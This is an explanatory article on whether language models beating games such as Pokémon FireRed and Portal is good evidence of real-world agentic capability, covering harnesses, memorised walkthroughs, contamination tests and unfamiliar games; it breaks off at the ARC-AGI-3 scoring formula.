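# Objections that video game performance poorly represents real-world agentic capability

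## The inference from beating a game to doing real work

Since early 2025, developers have let large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, play commercial video games, often on a public livestream. The early attempts went badly. Claude spent days lost in the first caves of *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s Game Boy role-playing game that many children have finished. By late 2026, newer models had completed several Pokémon games and the puzzle game *Portal*, and had killed *Minecraft*'s final boss, a dragon.

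Many people take these results as evidence of what models can do outside games. A model that finishes *Pokémon Red* has followed one goal through thousands of small decisions with nobody telling it what to do next. That looks like agentic capability, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by choosing actions, observing results and adjusting, without step-by-step human direction. A model would need the same ability for a long-horizon task at work, meaning one with hundreds or thousands of dependent steps, such as moving a large program from one database to another. Critics doubt that finishing a game is good evidence of this ability. Most of their objections imply that games make models look more capable than they are, but one implies that games make them look less capable.

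### How a language model plays a game

A language model by itself only turns input into text. To play a game, it needs a harness (some authors say "scaffold"), which is the software around the model that supplies its observations, tools and memory and carries out its actions. The harness captures the screen and sends the picture to the model, sometimes with other information. The model writes its reasoning and then a command, such as a list of buttons. The harness presses those buttons in an emulator, a program that imitates the console, then captures the screen again.

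*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the blogger qingze, is one of the fullest public accounts of this loop. In July 2026, qingze let Claude Fable 5 play *Pokémon FireRed*. On each turn the model received one screenshot and the text of its own notes. It had two tools, one for pressing buttons and one for rewriting the notes. Most of its commands combined several presses (3.3 on average), such as five taps of the A button to get through a conversation or five steps up a corridor. It took 1,785 turns to win the first of the game's eight badges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, moved even more slowly in 2025. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes it writing a paragraph of reasoning before each button press.

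Memory has to be managed separately, because a model can take in only so much text and imagery at once (its context window) and a screenshot every turn soon fills it. After every 20 turns, qingze's harness asked the model to summarize its progress, then deleted the history and kept the summary. The notes survived because the harness inserted them again on every turn. Summaries lose detail, and models can mishandle their notes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once deleted everything it had written about a cave called Mt. Moon because it mistakenly believed it had already got through. Newer systems lose less. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, describes a feature of the company's coding tool Codex that lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes missed.

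Harnesses also differ in what they show the model. A vision-only harness shows it screenshots but no data from the game's memory. Many others add game-state data, such as coordinates or passable tiles, which they read from the game's memory and give to the model as text. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* reports that the harness for that run supplied the character's position, the team's make-up and the layout of the map. The harness also drew a grid over the screen, kept a text map of explored ground, and let the model hand hard stretches to copies of itself, one for planning routes and one for boulder puzzles. The label "vision-only" needs checking against the code, because qingze examined nine well-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots.

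A run is one attempt by one model, in one harness, at one game. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on Pokémon, describes a harness along five dimensions, and two runs of the same game can differ on all of them: how the harness represents the game state, which tools it offers, how it handles memory, what feedback it gives, and whether anyone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further for the task).

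### The milestones

These are the results that people cite most, with two newer ones at the end.

- Early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails to finish *Pokémon Red*. Its second run ended after 35,000 actions with two badges, as Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, reports.
- May 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro finishes *Pokémon Blue*, in 406 hours by the count of Karten and colleagues.
- Later in 2025: GPT-5 finishes *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, against 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.
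- May 2026: Claude Opus 4.7 finishes *Pokémon Red*, the first Claude model to do so, as a post on the forum LessWrong, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, recounts.
- June 2026: Claude Fable 5 finishes *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, Anthropic announces in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra finishes *Portal* in about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.
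- October 2026: four Gemini 4 agents, sharing tips and warnings, kill *Minecraft*'s Ender Dragon with no human intervention, as Dent (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, reports.
- November 2026: the best models win the card game *Slay the Spire* more than 90 percent of the time at its easiest setting and up to 20 percent at its hardest, as Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found for the research group Epoch AI.

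The list shows fast progress, but it isn't a scale, because hours, steps and tool calls are different units. Even a "step" can mean one button press in one harness and a queue of presses in another. Karten and colleagues point out that the 2025 runs used different games, harnesses and criteria, which made meaningful comparison between the models impossible. Long runs also still go wrong in odd ways. In a 141-hour *Minecraft* test in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got further than any previous AI system, then spent several hours growing potatoes after an explosion killed its character, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

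### Five premises

David Hershey, who built the Claude stream, works at Anthropic with customers who are making their own agents. He told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude copes when it "needs to work over a very long period of time", so he was using the game as evidence about agents in general. Anthropic did something similar when it announced Fable 5. Under a heading on memory and long context, it wrote that the model stays focused through long-running tasks, and supported this with results from *Slay the Spire*. Keeping notes in files had improved Fable 5's play in that game three times as much as it improved the older Opus 4.8's.

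Developers are often more careful than their audiences. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast behind the *Portal* run, was impressed to see a general-purpose agent finish the game but told people not to treat the run as a benchmark. On the project page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the independent engineer who ran the Gemini stream asked viewers not to take its rivalry with the Claude stream as "a serious competition". Hershey cared more about how a model got stuck and unstuck than about whether it finished. He acknowledged that a later model might beat the game thanks to a tiny set of added skills, and that he would then have little left to learn from the game.

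Specialists in testing call this issue construct validity, meaning the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. The inference from "this model finished the game" to "this model can carry out long real tasks on its own" depends on five premises.

1. The model worked out its play and did not recall it.
2. The game does not reward weak play.
3. The success belongs to the model and not to its harness or to special tuning.
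4. The result would repeat.
5. The demands of the game match those of real work.

Critics of the first premise argue that models have read the many online walkthroughs for famous games. If a model recites a route from memory, its run demonstrates recall rather than planning, and the result overstates its agentic capability. This objection may apply to Fable 5's *FireRed* run, because in qingze's replication the model named events in its reasoning before they appeared on screen.

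The objection to the second premise is that a game's rules can also make a model seem more capable than it is. If a player can lose and try again without serious consequences, a model with poor judgement can finish the game by making enough attempts.

Critics object to the third premise in two ways, both of which imply that the reported result overstates the model's ability. The harness may find routes or read the map, in which case the model gets credit for work it didn't do. Or the developer may have trained the model on the game later used to showcase it.

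The fourth premise is less one-sided, because luck in a single run, such as the *Portal* result, can make a model look better or worse than it is. But developers announce victories more readily than defeats and do not always give the number of attempts, so in practice this objection also mostly lowers the estimate.

The fifth premise, that success in games transfers to real work, would remain in doubt even if a model had beaten an unfamiliar, unforgiving game without help in twenty out of twenty attempts. If jobs demand things that games leave out, then success in games overstates readiness for work. Defenders of game tests reply that long games require the same persistence and error recovery as long jobs. Results from actual work give some reason for doubt. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its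 own staff's work in late 2026, none met its standard for an employee.

Arithmetic shows how the first four objections work. Let *p* be the chance that a model with real agentic capability finishes the game, and *q* the chance that a model without it does. By Bayes' rule, a win multiplies the odds that the model is capable by *p*/*q*. With invented figures of 90 percent for *p* and 10 percent for *q*, a win multiplies the odds by nine, which is strong evidence. If a memorized route, endless retries or a helpful harness raises *q* to 60 percent, the same win multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Selective reporting has a similar effect. If a developer makes five independent attempts and publishes only the best, the chance of at least one win rises from 10 percent to about 41 percent for the model without the capability and from 90 percent to nearly 100 percent for the model with it, so the multiplier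 falls from nine to about 2.4.

None of these objections shows that a model lacks agentic capability, since even a factor of 1.5 is above one and so still favors capability. The objections weaken the evidence for capability by an amount that depends on the particular run. The fifth objection is not part of this calculation because it concerns whether "capable" means capable at games or capable at work.

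### The reverse inference

People also infer from failure, reasoning that a model must lack the ability to plan if it cannot finish a game that children finish. Bradshaw drew roughly this conclusion from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet stream. On its second run, the model needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, while an average person, by Bradshaw's figure, finishes the entire game in 26. It walked in loops and kept trying to talk to opponents it had already beaten. The run ended because the model never worked out that it had to speak to a character named Bill. Bradshaw judged that Claude was good at short-term reasoning but had a poor memory and weak "executive function", by which he meant handling goals, priorities and attention. He suspected that AI would need a new paradigm to fix this.

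This argument needs a different assumption from the five above. A win counts as evidence of capability only if weak models rarely win, while a loss counts as evidence against it only if able models rarely lose. With the same invented figures, a loss divides the odds that a model is capable by nine. But if something unrelated to planning cuts the able model's chance of finishing from 90 percent to 20 percent, a loss multiplies those odds by about 0.89, which is almost no evidence.

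The perception objection is that eyesight is such a factor. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, the game researcher Julian Togelius puts understanding what the pixels mean first among the difficulties a language model faces in a game. Engadget reported that poor vision was a main cause of Claude's trouble in *Pokémon Red*, and Hershey let Claude read the game's memory partly for that reason. One commenter on Bradshaw's post proposed separating Claude's weaknesses into memory, vision and executive function, and guessed that its executive function might already be at human level or above, though its memory and vision problems made this hard to tell. The commenter also questioned the comparison with humans, having failed at age eight or nine to leave the game's first room, where the player has to stand on a carpet and press down.

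If the perception objection is right, failures in games understate a model's ability to plan, and the estimate should go up. Developers usually compensate for poor perception by giving the model game-state data, but this strengthens the objection to the third premise because the data is help from the harness. Removing that help makes the result easier to attribute to the model, though a failure may then reflect only poor perception, such as not seeing a wall.

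## Memorized walkthroughs and game knowledge

People disputed the first premise, that the model worked out its play rather than recalling it, as soon as Claude's first Pokémon stream drew attention. LessWrong user zchuang complained about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes material that reveals how to do the test. Zchuang thought it was worse for Pokémon than for chess because players have put so many guides online. A commenter in the thread suspected it was much worse for chess because there are so many direct examples of board positions and moves.

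Both could be right, since they refer to different kinds of memory. A Pokémon guide gives a route through the game, while a chess archive gives something closer to a policy, in that it shows the usual move in a familiar position. Models also absorb facts, such as which types of Pokémon are strong against others.

Knowing facts about a game saves a player some trial and error, but the player still has to work through most of the game. In an example from *Zork* in *TALES* (2025), a test suite of text adventures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a nearby danger might be a grue and that its lantern should protect it. The game had not yet mentioned grues, which are monsters that lurk in the dark. This knowledge helped the model avoid one possible death, but it still had to find its way through the dungeon.

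A memorized route helps more because it removes the need to search. Suppose a game has 50 places where the player must choose among four paths, only one of them right. A player who tries the paths in random order takes an average of 1.5 wrong turns at each place, or 75 in all. If a wrong turn uses 20 actions, remembering the route saves 1,500 actions. A test that stops after 2,000 actions would then rank a player who remembers the route far above one who doesn't, even if both are equally good at exploring.

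A policy raises the score when positions are familiar and the usual move is right. It helps less in unfamiliar positions, and it lowers the score when someone has changed the rules so that the usual move is a mistake.

### The FireRed claim and its replication

Anthropic described the harness behind Fable 5's win in *FireRed*, a remake of *Pokémon Red*, as "minimal, vision-only". According to the caption of a time-lapse video, the harness also had no maps or navigation aids. Anthropic did not publish the harness code, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

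Qingze Hu, who blogs as qingze, tried to check the claim by rebuilding the harness from public clues. Hu kept the basic loop of David Hershey's publicly released starter kit, which sends Claude screenshots and game-state data, and removed everything that Anthropic's caption excluded. Where Anthropic had given no details, Hu chose the harder option, so the game kept running while the model was thinking and there was only one attempt. The rebuilt harness is about 800 lines of code and stops the run if anything but the screenshot and the notes reaches the model. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of the game.

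The run had cost $65.40 when the model earned its first badge at turn 1,785. At the 2,000-turn limit, the model had three Pokémon and had reached Route 3, the road beyond the first gym. Hu concluded that a model could play from screenshots alone and that finishing the game was a matter of budget, probably tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars. The conclusion about finishing the game is an extrapolation from one badge out of eight, and Hu noted that the hardest places to navigate come later.

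Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. The model planned to walk north to Viridian City afterward, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop, and take it back to Professor Oak in exchange for a Pokédex. The shop clerk did not hand over the parcel until turn 219. The model also wrote English place names throughout, although the screen showed Chinese ones. On Route 3 it recognized an opponent by his opening line, a famous remark about shorts, and tried to remember which Pokémon he used.

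Hu's post has a small inconsistency. Its table of milestones puts the first battle with the rival at turn 72, before the note that predicts it. This doesn't affect the evidence about the parcel, because the table lists its delivery at turn 278. That evidence also doesn't rely on the model's account of its own thinking, since the item's name could not have come from the screen.

The note shows that Fable 5 remembered a route, but not how much the memory helped. Hu tried to find out by running the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, also in Chinese. In 763 turns, with restarts that sent it back to the beginning, the model never got across Route 29, an early stretch of road. It knew roughly where to go but could not find the gap in a line of ledges. Hu thinks the model remembered *FireRed* like a script and *Crystal* only in outline. That may be right, but the games also differ in graphics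 and layout, so the model may have missed the gap because it read the screen poorly.

A second comparison used the same game with a different model. In Hu's *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, played the same Chinese version of *FireRed* for 2,000 actions without winning a badge. It ended in the middle of Viridian Forest, which Fable 5 had reached by about action 700. Kimi K3 also predicted that the clerk would give it Oak's Parcel, so knowing the plot was not enough. It did not know the map and had to find out by trial whether the laboratory lay north or south. Hu took this as a sign that map memory matters a great deal. But the two models differ in other ways. Kimi K3 wasted about 470 turns on a mistake in its own notes, and even without those turns it would have needed roughly twice as many as Fable 5 to get as far.

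The model recalled game knowledge in *Sapphire* as well as in *FireRed*. Hu reports in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that the model won its first *Sapphire* badge in August, near turn 1,110. Before entering a wood, it had written down which fight and which scene to expect there. It called the game *Ruby* throughout its notes. *Ruby* and *Sapphire* are twin versions with different villains, Team Magma and Team Aqua, and the model hedged by writing "Team Aqua/Magma" and never checked which version it was playing. Hu credited the faster badge mainly to changes in the harness, which now let the model organize its notes as it liked and no longer included advice to use short button sequences.

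### Why the prompt did not remove the knowledge

Hu had tried to prevent this by including the sentence "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games" in the instructions Fable 5 received at every turn. The instructions also said to trust only the screen and its notes, and to believe the screen if its memory conflicted with it.

An instruction not to use prior knowledge can't block a model's knowledge of Pokémon, because that knowledge isn't stored separately. Training spreads what a model learns across its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to produce each word, and a prompt is more text for those same weights to process. The instruction can make the model rely less on a guess, but it can't prevent the guess from arising. Following it literally would also make play impossible, since a model needs prior knowledge even to recognize a health bar.

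Fable 5 arguably obeyed the rule as written. It predicted that the rival would take Charmander, then waited for confirmation on screen before moving on. The rule mattered only when what was on screen differed from what the model remembered, which seldom happens in an official copy of a famous game.

The vision-only restriction has a similar limit. A vision-only harness restricts what the model observes during the game, but not what it already knew beforehand. Hu accepted that everything Anthropic wrote about the run was accurate, because the company made a claim about the harness and never said that the model was new to the game. "Vision alone" does not imply that the model found its way through an unknown world by looking.

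Removing the harness's aids may make memory more important. A model that remembers a game's map has little advantage over one that doesn't if the harness supplies the map, but if the harness supplies only screenshots, remembering it may determine which model gets through. Vision-only results therefore reflect the model more than the harness, but they don't separate the model's ability to see and plan from what it has read.

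### A test for recall in a courtroom game

Logs can show that a model remembers something, but researchers need to compare several models to estimate how much memory affects scores. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) did this as part of a larger benchmark of 13 models on six well-known games: *Super Mario Bros.*, *Tetris*, *Sokoban*, *Candy Crush*, *2048* and *Ace Attorney*. The researchers ran each game with and without a harness that could describe the screen in text and keep a record of past moves. Without the harness, 60 percent of runs beat random play, excluding text-only models. With it, 86.7 percent did.

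The researchers judged contamination negligible in four of the games because they have so many possible positions. They worried more about *Ace Attorney*, in which the player is a defense lawyer who exposes contradictions in testimony, because fans have posted the full script online. So they asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations of the first two cases. A program then rated how closely each answer matched the script in meaning.

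Models that came closer to the script also tended to score higher in the game. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 none. OpenAI's o3 had the closest match and scored 23 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini had the most distant and scored 1. However, the best player, OpenAI's o1 with 26 points, ranked fourth for similarity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third but scored 6.

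This correlation could arise even if the models didn't rely on memory, because a stronger model might both remember more text and reason better. The researchers therefore replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and key contradictions. They also told the models to forget the game and to give a cause, evidence and effect for every action. Across the six models they compared before and after these changes, the correlation between similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

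*lmgame-Bench* says the correlation disappeared, which is too strong. The second figure is not statistically significant, but with only six models a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A correlation of 0.62 still means that similarity accounts for about 38 percent of the variation in scores, down from 76 percent. Six models are also too few to rule out chance as the reason for the fall. Because the researchers changed the names, wording and instructions together, it is unclear which change mattered. The researchers also found that o3's ratings of the models' reasoning matched the new ranking well, which supports their reading, although o3 was itself one of the six models.

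The same caution applies to their more reassuring result for *Super Mario Bros.* They shuffled ten frames from the start of the first level and asked six models to put them back in order. No model placed more than about 31 percent correctly. The correlation between this skill and game performance was in the direction contamination would predict, and about 0.7 on one measure, but it was not significant, so the test was probably too small to settle the matter. A separate check gave better grounds for doubting that the models remembered the level. Five models described it from memory, and their descriptions matched it less closely than a description of the next level did.

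### Habitual moves in chess

Replacing names disrupts a remembered script, but a policy for choosing moves can still work because the position on the board stays the same. Chess allows more direct tests of memorization. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) graded 1,500 positions by familiarity. A third came from common openings, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For another third, they played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions absent from that database. They made the rest by placing pieces on the board at random, subject to the basic rules. A chess engine measured how much each move a model suggested worsened the player's position.

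GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all played worse and suggested illegal moves much more often as the chess positions became less familiar. The increase in illegal moves is more telling, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who applied them would not break them more often on an unfamiliar board. With little or no reasoning before each move, the models played about as badly as a random player in the scattered positions. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because illegal moves received the maximum penalty and the random player chose only legal ones. More reasoning improved the moves, but each extra token brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions.

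In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested models on positions where the familiar chess move is wrong. Atomic chess uses the ordinary board, pieces and notation, but a capture explodes the pieces next to it. A capture that wins material in ordinary chess can therefore destroy the player's own pieces. Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones, in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 play the positions under both sets of rules, and measured how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning.

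In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti found that the models they tested lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much win probability under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models were making some use of the atomic rules, since performance collapsed when Co and Konuganti removed the statement of them. The effect was hidden in positions that weren't filtered for conflict. Co and Konuganti present the filter as a way to measure the worst case, so the ratios don't describe an average atomic game.

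These errors may reflect the difficulty of atomic chess rather than memorization, since an experienced human player trying the variant for the first time would probably make some of them too. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for what Co and Konuganti call "unpropagated refutation", in which the model correctly works out that a move is bad under atomic rules, then plays it. By that point the model has already done the hard part, and it seems to play the move out of old habit.

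A *FireRed* run can't reveal a problem like this. The game's rules and map match the guides, so the remembered action is nearly always good. A model that followed habit could score about as well as one that checked each habit against the situation.

### Knowing a route and following it

Defenders of game tests reply that a model that has memorized a guide still has to play the game. Karten and colleagues argue that using Pokémon knowledge to make a long series of decisions, with much of the game hidden from view, is fundamentally different from the retrieval tasks in which contamination usually inflates scores. Their 2025 competition supports this argument. Models had to reach and beat the first gym leader in *Pokémon Emerald*, and although the game has plenty of online guides, none made real progress without a sophisticated harness.

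Other researchers call this the knowing-doing gap, meaning that a model can state what to do in a game and still fail to do it. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of 34 short adventure games that once ran in web browsers, reports a clear case in GPT-4o, an older model. It tested whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer questions about specific moments in the games without having played them. Claude showed no sign of contamination. Three of GPT-4o's ten answers showed contamination and made-up content, and in one case its answer showed knowledge of something in the game, but it failed to carry out the matching action when it played. In the same harness, GPT-4o completed 4.6 percent of the games' milestones and Claude 6.6 percent, so GPT-4o's prior knowledge gave it no visible lead.

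In conference slides about *Lmgame Bench*, Lanxiang Hu, Mingjia Huo and colleagues describe models that correctly planned to jump over a pipe in *Super Mario Bros.* but could not judge how long to hold the jump.

A model that knows a game's plot can also lose time because it keeps poor notes. Hu's *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness* traces Kimi K3's 470-turn detour to its notes. The model delivered Oak's Parcel and recorded the delivery, but 16 minutes later it rewrote its notes without that line and put the errand back on its list. It then walked back to the first town to repeat the errand. Knowing the plot did not prevent the mistake, because the plot does include fetching the parcel, and only its notes could show that the model had already finished that part.

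*FlashAdventure* also comes close to directly measuring how much knowing the route helps. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a list of the correct subtasks for two games. In a Sherlock Holmes mystery, the model completed every milestone in 758 turns with the list, but completed only one milestone in 1,000 turns without it. In an escape game that depended on recognizing complex patterns, it could not reach the first milestone even with the list. Knowing the route can therefore account for nearly all of a player's progress if its weakness is deciding what to do, but can make no difference if it struggles with something else.

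This makes the reply more convincing for old models than for new ones. In 2025 most models could not follow a route they had read, so the guides did little to help a weak planner finish. For a model that reads the screen and presses buttons reliably, the route decides the outcome, as it does for Claude in the Sherlock Holmes game. In the earlier calculation, memory raises *q*, the chance that a model without real agentic capability wins, only once the model can act on what it remembers.

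Still, guides alone can't explain the progress. *Emerald* and *Sapphire* share a region and a first gym leader, Roxanne, and guides to both had been online for about two decades when the 2025 competitors struggled to reach her. In August 2026, Fable 5 beat her working from screenshots. Either the newer model executes much better or it remembers the guides more precisely, and probably both. Larger models tend to recall more. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu mentions a small model that mixed up the starting Pokémon of two different regions, and leaves open whether Fable 5's better memory came from public text or deliberate training.

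### Whether recall would also serve at work

Another reply is that models do recall routes, but that this does not matter because doctors, accountants and programmers also work from textbooks, manuals and answers posted online. Recall should help a model that has read this material at work, as it does in *FireRed*. A test that removed all prior knowledge would measure something that few jobs require.

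How far this holds depends on the task. The examples below are illustrative.

| Task | What public text supplies | What the worker has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Install a popular database on a new server | The whole procedure | Very little |
| Move a company's program from one database to another | The general method and the common mistakes | Which parts of this program depend on the old database, mostly by reading its code |
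| Decide which customers keep special prices in a new billing system | General accounting practice | Who agreed to each price and why, often by asking people |
| Release software at a company with unusual rules | The usual practice, which is wrong here | The company's own rules and when they apply |

*FireRed* is most like the first task. Every copy of the game has the same map, so one player's guide works for everyone. Companies differ in their programs, customers and habits, and public text about a profession seldom describes where to find things in a particular office. A model starting an office job is in roughly the same position as Kimi K3, which had a good idea of the game's story but no map.

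There is direct evidence that models can handle the second kind of task. Anthropic reports that at the payments company Stripe, Fable 5 carried out a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. No public walkthrough covers Stripe's private code. Anthropic also tested its models on unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, asking how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. The models did better than specialized ones, though they had no published answers to recall. These results weaken any suggestion that Fable 5 can only repeat what it has memorized. They don't show that game performance predicts performance at work, because they would count just as much if the model had never played *FireRed*. In the Stripe case, the model also had a written account of the system it was working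 on, since it could read the code.

The other two tasks pose a harder problem for the reply. No amount of reading reveals why a sales manager once promised a customer a discount, and a worker who guesses from what companies usually do may get it wrong. Recall can do harm where local rules contradict common practice. *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, by Co and Konuganti, makes this connection, pointing out that agents at work routinely meet tools with unusual behavior and organization-specific policies. Its evidence comes from a board game, so it doesn't show how often a model at work would state a company's rule and then break it, but it does show that putting a rule in the prompt doesn't always make a model follow it.

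Recall is therefore a fair part of the score if the job has one standard procedure, but it is misleading if the worker has to discover local facts. A game with no guide to remember would give better evidence about jobs that require such discovery. One example is the ROM hack (a fan-made modification of an official game) in which Hu's next run with Fable 5 got only to the middle of the first mission.

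## Play in games the models cannot have memorized

The ROM hack was *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a Spanish fan project that Hu ran in a Chinese translation from January 2026. The player joins Team Rocket, the criminal gang that the hero of the official game fights, and works up from recruit. The game was too new and obscure to appear much in Fable 5's training data. Hu used the same model, harness and 2,000-turn limit as in the *FireRed* run, so that the main difference would be whether the model had trained on a guide to the game.

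Some of Fable 5's prior knowledge still applied in the hack, including its knowledge of how Pokémon battles work. The game also opens in a warehouse that appears late in *FireRed*, and the model recalled that the original warehouse had doors with passwords. But it had not memorized where to go, whom to talk to or what would happen next.

| Over 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | Team Rocket hack |
|---|---|---|
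| Progress | First badge, then part of Route 3 | Middle of the prologue's first mission |
| Time a person needs to get as far | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Share of the main story | About 10% | About 1% |
| Text the model wrote, in tokens (word fragments) | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
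| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |

The tenfold gap in story completed exaggerates the effect, because the hack is a much longer game. Hu measured progress as a fraction of each game's length, about 25 hours for the main story of *FireRed* and 60 to 80 hours or more for the hack. The gap is roughly threefold when measured by how long a person would take to get as far. The harness could not detect real collisions, so Hu counted how often the model wrote the word "blocked". The model used it 3.4 times as often per turn in the hack, but only about 1.9 times as often per token, because it wrote 80 percent more there.

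Even so, Fable 5 clearly played worse. At turn 456 in the logs, it stood in front of a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball emblem, guessed it was something like a Pokémon Center (where players heal their team), and walked past. Nearly five hours later, a character gave it an errand involving a chef at the Pokémon Center. The model wrote this down correctly, then went back to the base where it had started. At turn 1,968 it was still guessing where the Pokémon Center was.

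The model still played deliberately. After losing to another recruit, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its Pokémon and won. It worked out that it could surf on light blue water but not dark blue, and it kept a list of dead ends. It updated its notes about as often as in *FireRed* (66 times versus 68). Hu concluded that the model could understand the story and correct itself, but could not turn what it saw on the screen into a map. Near the end, the model tried to write a map in its own notation.

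It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the missing guide. There was only one run of each game, and Hu acknowledged that the hack's warehouse is a maze, far harder to navigate than the town where *FireRed* begins. A model with no memory of either game might also have got further in *FireRed*.

In the earlier run on *Pokémon Crystal*, Fable 5 never got across one early road. If the presence of guides fully explained Fable 5's results, it should have done better in that official game than in the hack, but it arguably did worse. Trouble reading the screen could have held it back in both.

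### Checking what the model knows first

Hu inferred what Fable 5 knew from its notes and the age of the game. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured models' knowledge directly, before watching a model play. They wrote questions about how to progress through two official Pokémon games, *Red* and *Crystal*, and two fan-made ones, *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*, which have new regions and mechanics. Leading models answered almost perfectly on the official games but got less than 30 percent right on the fan-made ones.

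A guide can save a player a lot of searching. In *Pokémon Red*, for example, guards block the way into Saffron City until the player gives them a drink, sold from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city. A person has to stumble on this solution or hear about it from a character, but GPT-5 could state it before playing.

Ashok and colleagues then built an agent to play Pokémon games from start to finish. It could draw maps, set goals at several levels and store what it learned, but it received no data from the game's memory and no facts about the specific game it was playing. They ran it with Gemini-3.6-Flash on the official and fan-made games.

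On the first frame of *Red*, the agent planned to trigger the scene with Professor Oak by trying to walk out of town. Within 100 cycles of its program, it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival, reached the next city and picked up the parcel for the professor. Then its memory failed, and it went back to the laboratory and kept trying to choose a first Pokémon, although it already had one.

In *Brown*, the agent never got a first Pokémon. To get one, the player has to walk south to the next town, where the professor is. The agent left its house, went into other houses and talked to the people there, but it did not try to leave town in its first 100 cycles, and after that it got stuck in a loop. The same thing happened with the other pair of games, where the agent soon had a Pokémon in *Crystal* but never got one in *Prism*.

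The openings of *Red* and *Brown* are more comparable than Hu's two games, because both require the player to head out of the starting town. The agent did this at once in *Red* because it already knew about the scene that would follow, but in *Brown* it lacked that knowledge and didn't think to try the exits. This means that in *Red*, at least at the start, the agent relied on its memory of the guide instead of exploring.

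The result is weaker evidence about the best models, because Gemini-3.6-Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line and did not get far in *Red* either in this harness. Memory gave the agent a good opening there, but it earned no badges. The quiz results for *Crystal* also fit Hu's view that Fable 5 remembered that game only in outline, if Fable 5 resembles the models that took the quiz. A model can know every step of a game's story without knowing details of its maps, such as where the gap in a row of ledges is.

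### Games written to be unfamiliar

Fan-made Pokémon games share much of their design with the official ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, took a stricter approach by writing new games and keeping most of them secret. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 of these small games, which it calls environments. Anyone can play 25 of them. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

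Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

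The designers tried to make outside knowledge useless by leaving out words, numbers, recognizable pictures, and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things can be inside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both at no more than half the combined length of two separate programs. They also simulated random play and, except for some tutorial levels, aimed for levels that a random player would beat no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

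The secret games and random-play checks matter more to the question of memorization than the games' simplicity does. A model without agentic capability could win through memory or luck, and these precautions make both unlikely.

A player's score depends on action efficiency, meaning how many actions the player needs to finish a level compared with a human baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who finished that level on their first encounter with the game. If *h* is the baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took, the model's score for the level is

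(*h*/*a*)²

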